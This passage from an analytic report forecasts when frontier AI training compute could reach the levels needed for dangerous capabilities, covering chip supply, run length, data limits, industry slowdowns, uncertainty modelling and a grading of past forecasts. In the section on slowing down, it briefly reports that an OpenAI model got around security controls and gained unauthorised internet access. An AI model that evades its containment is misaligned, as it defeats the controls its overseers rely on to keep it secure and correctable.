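Leading developers can add chips faster than the total supply grows because they started with a small share of it. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. The cluster Nesov assumes for Mythos was 1.25% of that. Anthropic had roughly 7% of the world's AI chips and, on this assumption, used about a sixth of them for the run.

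If supply grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, the run outgrows supply by a factor of two each year, or 16 by spring 2030. That factor has to come from three sources:

16 = growth in developer's share of the world's chips × growth in run's share of the developer's chips × growth in run length

If the increase were split evenly, each factor would have to grow about 2.5-fold. The developer would then own or rent 19% of the world's AI chips and use 42% of them for a single run lasting seven and a half months. That is not impossible, but Josh You thought a similar commitment irresponsible even for three months.

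The first source is the most promising. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's chips between them and keep growing a third faster than the total:

20% × 1.33^2.5 ≈ 41%

20% × 1.33^5 ≈ 83%

The two companies would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. Most of the chips would come from other users, such as second-tier developers, companies that run open models, and makers of video and recommendation systems, who will not give them up for free. Epoch AI thinks the two companies' purchases probably contributed to the rise in chip rental prices in 2026.

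Once the leaders have most of the chips, their growth has to match the growth of supply. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would then need the whole industry's investment to rise by

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year

At this rate, spending would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that only a dramatic acceleration of economic growth could pay for this. If spending stopped growing, progress would not suddenly stop. Chips last for years, so a constant budget would keep adding to the stock, and each year's new chips are faster than the last.

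The second source, the run's share of a developer's own chips, depends on how much computation customers use. *AI in 2030* argues that serving customers will not crowd out training, because each can substitute for the other. If ten times more training cuts inference tenfold, a developer that uses 100 units of computation on inference and 1 on training could provide the same service with 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 to 20. The argument applies to whole budgets, though, and a developer can divide its training budget among many experiments and several models instead of using it on one large run.

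### How long a run can last

The limit on run length comes from the advantage of starting later with better chips and methods. In the simplest version of this trade-off, the value of a run that lasts L years is proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

where r is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly improvements in methods and hardware. The value is highest at L = 1 ÷ r. With Epoch AI's figures of 3 for methods and 1.35 for hardware:

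1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The best length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. It falls to 4.6 months if they improve tenfold a year and rises to about a year if they improve twofold a year.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large language models and projected that training runs would reach the length limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

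Actual runs may have stopped getting longer well before the limit. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier training had settled at around two months, and Nesov assumes three. The formula helps explain why, since a three-month run gets 67% of the value of an 8.6-month run, which occupies the chips for another five and a half months.

If training runs have already settled at two or three months, 3.6-fold growth is the right extrapolation from now on. If developers stretch runs to nine months, they get an additional one-time increase of three or four times.

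### Training data

The amount of data that makes best use of a given amount of computation rises with roughly its square root. By Nesov's estimate, a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP needs about 160 trillion tokens. Scaling that up to spring 2030:

at 5 × 10^28 FLOP: 160 trillion × √39 ≈ 1,000 trillion tokens

at 8 × 10^29 FLOP: 160 trillion × √625 = 4,000 trillion tokens

Nesov assumes that developers have about 200 trillion different tokens worth using, so they would be short by a factor of 5 or 20. *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public text written by people at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and suggests that images, audio and video could increase the total tenfold or more. It is unclear whether a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text.

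A developer can still carry out a run with too little data. Nesov's rule is to split the shortfall evenly between repeating the data and making the model larger than would otherwise be ideal. With a fivefold shortage, the developer makes about 2.2 passes through the data with a model 2.2 times the ideal size. With a 20-fold shortage, both numbers rise to 4.5, near the point where Nesov expects the rule to stop working. The run performs as many operations as it would with enough data, but the model learns less from each one, so Nesov expects a smaller improvement between the models of 2028 and 2031 than between those of 2026 and 2028.

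Models can also generate their own training material. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and produced trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. Generating such material takes a lot of computation, so a shortage of human text could shift developers' compute towards reinforcement learning without reducing the total. A data shortage probably won't prevent a training run of 10^29 FLOP, but it may make the run less useful than its size suggests.

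### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also choose to train more slowly than their chips allow. Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to do so in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up with what models can do. In the same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

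On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could be extended if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

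A six-week delay hardly changes a projection to 2030. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, so delaying the whole trend by that long would lower the figure for any given date by 17%, or 0.08 powers of ten. The true effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic keeps receiving chips during the delay and can start the postponed run on a larger cluster.

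The effect on capabilities is even smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the chips remain available for it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have turned to post-training anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

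Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when the industry first reaches a given capability.

Delays that apply to every new model add up. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this while AI takes over AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months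 and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. A waiting period could slow AI research considerably, but developers could still add chips, so the largest training run of 2030 might be no smaller.

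## Dating the close of the gap and stating the uncertainty

With a training requirement, a figure for the compute that developers now use and a growth rate for effective compute, an analyst can work out when the gap will close. The calculation has the same form as Davidson's for the time between his two requirements:

years to close = log10(training requirement ÷ compute now used) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

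The illustration below starts from Nesov's estimate for Claude Mythos, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in spring 2026. The requirements are made up and assume 2026 methods. Fifteenfold annual growth combines a fivefold increase in training compute with a threefold gain in efficiency. Fivefold annual growth could mean that training compute increases only 2.5-fold while efficiency doubles.

| Requirement (FLOP, 2026 methods) | Gap (powers of ten) | Years at 15× a year | Years at 5× a year |
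|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 0.9 | 0.8 (early 2027) | 1.3 (mid-2027) |
| 10^30 | 2.9 | 2.5 (autumn 2028) | 4.1 (mid-2030) |
| 10^33 | 5.9 | 5.0 (spring 2031) | 8.4 (autumn 2034) |

These are dates when the largest training run would reach the requirement, and harm could come earlier or later. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a critique of Cotra's forecast, Hobbhahn (2022) allowed up to four years for developers to build a transformative model and for that model to change the economy. But Hobbhahn also thought AI could become dangerous 5 to 15 years before it became transformative.

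### Which input moves the date most

The next table starts from the 10^30 requirement and 15-fold growth, which together give 2.5 years, and changes one input at a time. The ranges for growth rates and current compute come from estimates discussed earlier. The range for the requirement is a modest two powers of ten either way.

| Input | Range | Years to close | Spread (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
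| Training requirement | 10^28 to 10^32 FLOP | 0.8 to 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Efficiency gain per year | 10× to 1.5× | 1.7 to 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Growth of training compute per year | 6× to 2.5× | 2.3 to 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Compute now used | 3.1 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 to 3.0 | 0.9 |

The date the gap closes depends most on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, because each factor of ten in that requirement moves the date by about ten months. A fourfold error in the estimate of current compute moves it by only six months, so an analyst gains little from counting chips more carefully.

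Growth rates affect the date more when the gap is wide. If the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, the gap takes 3.5 to 6.7 years to close across the same range of efficiency gains. That spread is about as large as the spread from changing the requirement by two powers of ten either way.

### When the growth rate changes

The formula assumes constant growth. If growth changes, the analyst has to add up the powers of ten gained each year until the total equals the gap. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year until spring 2028, then slows to 7.5-fold a year because developers run into limits on spending and chip supply. Meeting the 10^30 requirement then takes 2.6 years instead of 2.5, since most of that gap closes before the slowdown. Meeting the 10^33 requirement takes 6.0 years instead of 5.0.

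Growth may also speed up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. If the pace doubled in powers of ten, from 15-fold to 225-fold a year, a gap of 2.9 powers of ten would close in 1.2 years. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year.

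That rate is extraordinary, and the evidence for it is weak. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, the gap closes in 1.8 years and efficiency has to improve ninefold a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold.

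When a trend changes, forecasters have to decide whether the new rate will last. Todd (2026) describes misjudging this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. One of those forecasts was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters on the same panel.

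### From single values to a distribution

Cotra used a very wide distribution for the amount of computation required, but Hobbhahn warned that her model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which computing got cheaper and methods improved. Distributions that change over time would have been better.

Using an average growth rate also makes the expected date too early, because slow growth delays the date by more than fast growth brings it forward. Suppose that effective compute is equally likely to grow 5-fold or 45-fold a year. The average is 1.18 powers of ten a year, or 15-fold growth, which would reach the 10^30 requirement in 2.5 years. Reaching it would actually take either 4.1 or 1.7 years, an average of 2.9.

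A Monte Carlo calculation handles many uncertain inputs at once by repeating the forecast with random values:

1. Give each input a range and say how likely the values within it are.
2. Draw one value for each input at random.
3. Start from current compute and add each year's growth until the total reaches the requirement, then note the date.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Sort the dates. The one in the middle is the median, and a tenth of the dates fall before the 10th percentile.

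Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the requirement is within 1.5 powers of ten of its central value. Suppose also that there is the same chance that training compute grows between 3.5-fold and 7-fold a year, and the same chance that efficiency grows between 1.9-fold and 4.8-fold a year.

| Central requirement (FLOP) | Errors in the two growth rates | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
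|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | Independent | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10^30 | Move together | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 10^33 | Independent | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 10^33 | Move together | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

For the 10^30 requirement, there is a 3% chance that developers had already used enough compute by spring 2026, and a 10% chance that the gap stays open until late 2030 or beyond. Giving only "autumn 2028" would leave out both possibilities.

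### Errors that move together

Both growth rates depend on the supply of chips, so their errors are linked. When chips are scarce, rents rise and developers can afford less compute for their largest runs. Researchers also get fewer chips for experiments, so methods improve more slowly. Independent errors would partly cancel, because one rate would sometimes be too high when the other was too low. Linking the errors leaves the median unchanged but moves the 90th percentile for the 10^33 requirement a year later.

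Errors in the estimated requirement can also be linked to errors in the estimated rate of efficiency progress. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, Cotra's medium-horizon gap is 4.8 powers of ten and takes 4.2 years to close. If it improves tenfold a year, the gap is only 1.4 powers of ten and takes 0.8 years to close, because faster progress lowers the requirement more before 2026 and closes the remaining gap faster afterwards. An analyst who applied the tenfold rate only to future progress would get 2.8 years.

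Forecasters can also update a forecast on new evidence by discarding the simulation runs that don't match it. Lifland and colleagues got their median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher this way. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which implies that the speed-up had been growing more slowly than in most of the remaining runs. The method's weakness is that few runs match an unexpected event, in this case fewer than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. The remaining runs use unusual combinations of inputs, which the forecasters probably thought about least when they chose the distributions.

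A simulation also leaves out any source of error that its builders didn't think of. Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes gives examples for Cotra's model. Some crucial tasks may lack training data or be impossible to learn by trial and error, which would delay transformative AI. A breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could instead make most of the trial and error unnecessary and bring transformative AI much sooner.

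Forecasters often allow for such surprises by adjusting the result by hand. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes several of these adjustments. Lifland's earlier model put a superhuman coder in December 2028, and Lifland moved the date to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 the later date still looked better, so Lifland moved the new forecast later too, but by less. Three months later, Lifland and the other forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Widening the range in both directions is safer, because unknown problems can make a forecast too late as well as too early.

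### What Cotra and Davidson got wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with data that Epoch AI had since collected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises the results. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in efficiency, which improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% they expected. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold their inputs implied.

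The closing-date formula shows how much each error mattered. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so in 2020 the gap to Cotra's medium-horizon figure was 11 powers of ten.

| Inputs corrected | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to close | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 20 | 2040 |
| Training compute only | 4.7× | 16 | 2036 |
| Efficiency only | 8.3× | 12 | 2032 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11 | 2031 |

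Correcting efficiency alone removes most of the error. Cotra's own median was later than 2040, partly because she expected growth to slow down.

Cotra had lowered her efficiency figure from image recognition because she thought researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made the estimate worse. Trying different values helps only if the range includes the true one. Alexander adds that Cotra did test her conclusions with different inputs, but she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

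Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox reached that date by changing the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then assumed that the models of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The 2.5% was a judgement, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. The 2030 date is an average over scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035.

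The comparison is good evidence that Cotra and Davidson underestimated efficiency gains. It is weaker evidence that the corrected model is right, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. The 2030 date agrees with other forecasts, but many of them rely on the same data.

Hobbhahn had reached a similar conclusion about efficiency with two more years of data than Cotra had. Hobbhahn kept the structure of Cotra's model but assumed that efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. Hobbhahn also lowered the estimate of the computation a model needs relative to a brain and gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. These changes moved the median date from 2052 to 2036. By December 2023 Hobbhahn thought 2036 was too late and expected artificial general intelligence by 2030 or earlier.

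### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't know when the 2021 story was written could have taken it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of that period.

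The group uses its scenario as a forecasting tool. It waits, compares events with the story, and estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario. It then stretches the rest of the story to match:

new date = publication date + (date in the scenario − publication date) ÷ relative pace

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027, starting about 21 months after the scenario's publication. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, AI would start taking over its own development 32 months after publication, in December 2027. The group also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the estimated start to mid-2028.

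Individual predictions missed in both directions.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about compute, where events were mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project considered compute less important than what models could do, so it preferred to average by category, which gave 58% to 66%.

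In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Part of the rise may come from changes in method. The group had dropped some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, where *AI 2027* was badly wrong about SWE-bench. It had also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, but that probably lowered the average.

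The forecasters are grading themselves, which is an obvious weakness. They choose which predictions to count and how to average them, and they have to estimate how much AI has actually sped up research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. It argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which have little direct connection with how useful AI is. One of the forecasters replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, which does reflect usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

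Todd, an outsider, counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, which gives some support. Todd's figure for the overall pace, 70% to 90%, comes from the AI Futures Project itself, but Todd's revenue comparison doesn't depend on it. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd also notes that *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, not their median forecast. The most likely date can be well before the median when there are many ways for things to take longer, so the writers should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

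Research speed-up had been the furthest behind the AI 2027 scenario, but the November update by Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead, relying mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Such a large change in under three months is more a sign of how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up than evidence about AI 2027's accuracy.

### Mistakes that shift the date

**Mixing number formats** can distort a growth rate as well as a single estimate. Hobbhahn expected price-performance to double only every 2.8 to 3 years, then withdrew the forecast because it relied on 32-bit speeds. Developers had moved to shorter formats and to chips with special units for them, where price-performance improved faster. Analysts make the opposite error when they treat the one-time gain from a switch of format as lasting growth. If runs grow 3.5-fold a year in the same format and developers move from 16-bit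 to 8-bit over two years, recorded growth will be about 4.9-fold a year. Extending that rate for another five years overstates the final run almost sixfold. If the growth rate changes when the analyst leaves out the models trained in the newest format, the switch may be distorting it.

An analyst counts efficiency twice by lowering the requirement each year and also using the growth of effective compute. In the 10^30 example, the gap then appears to shrink 45-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and to close in 1.7 years instead of 2.5. An analyst can check for this error by calculating the date twice, once with a fixed requirement and 15-fold annual growth, and once with a requirement that falls threefold a year and compute that grows fivefold. The two dates should be identical.

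It is easy to treat a lower bound as a median when it is the only published measurement. In the simple formula for an automated coder, replacing Kokotajlo's median of 2 for the present speed-up with METR's lowest figure of 1.04 delays the predicted date by almost two years. Some readers make the opposite mistake with Cotra's brain-based figures, taking them as a best guess when she meant them as a soft upper limit on the requirement. Phrases such as "at least", "up to" and "could not rule out" in the original source are a reason to check how the number is being used.

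The most dangerous mistake is to treat a missed date as proof of safety. Alexander describes a similar error, the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people act as if nothing unusual will happen because nobody can be sure of the forecast. In the simulation for 10^30 FLOP, the median time for the gap to close is 2.5 years. If the gap is still open then, half of the simulated runs remain and their median is 3.4 years, so missing the date moves the forecast later by about a year. AI Futures Project expects its forecasts to become less certain if progress looks slow, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

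How far to move the forecast depends on which input was wrong. If the largest runs turned out smaller than expected, the gap is still wide, and a new date can be calculated from the same growth rates. If a run reached 10^30 FLOP and the capability didn't appear, the estimated requirement was too low by an unknown amount. The capability might then need only twice as much compute, which would take about three months to reach at 15-fold annual growth.
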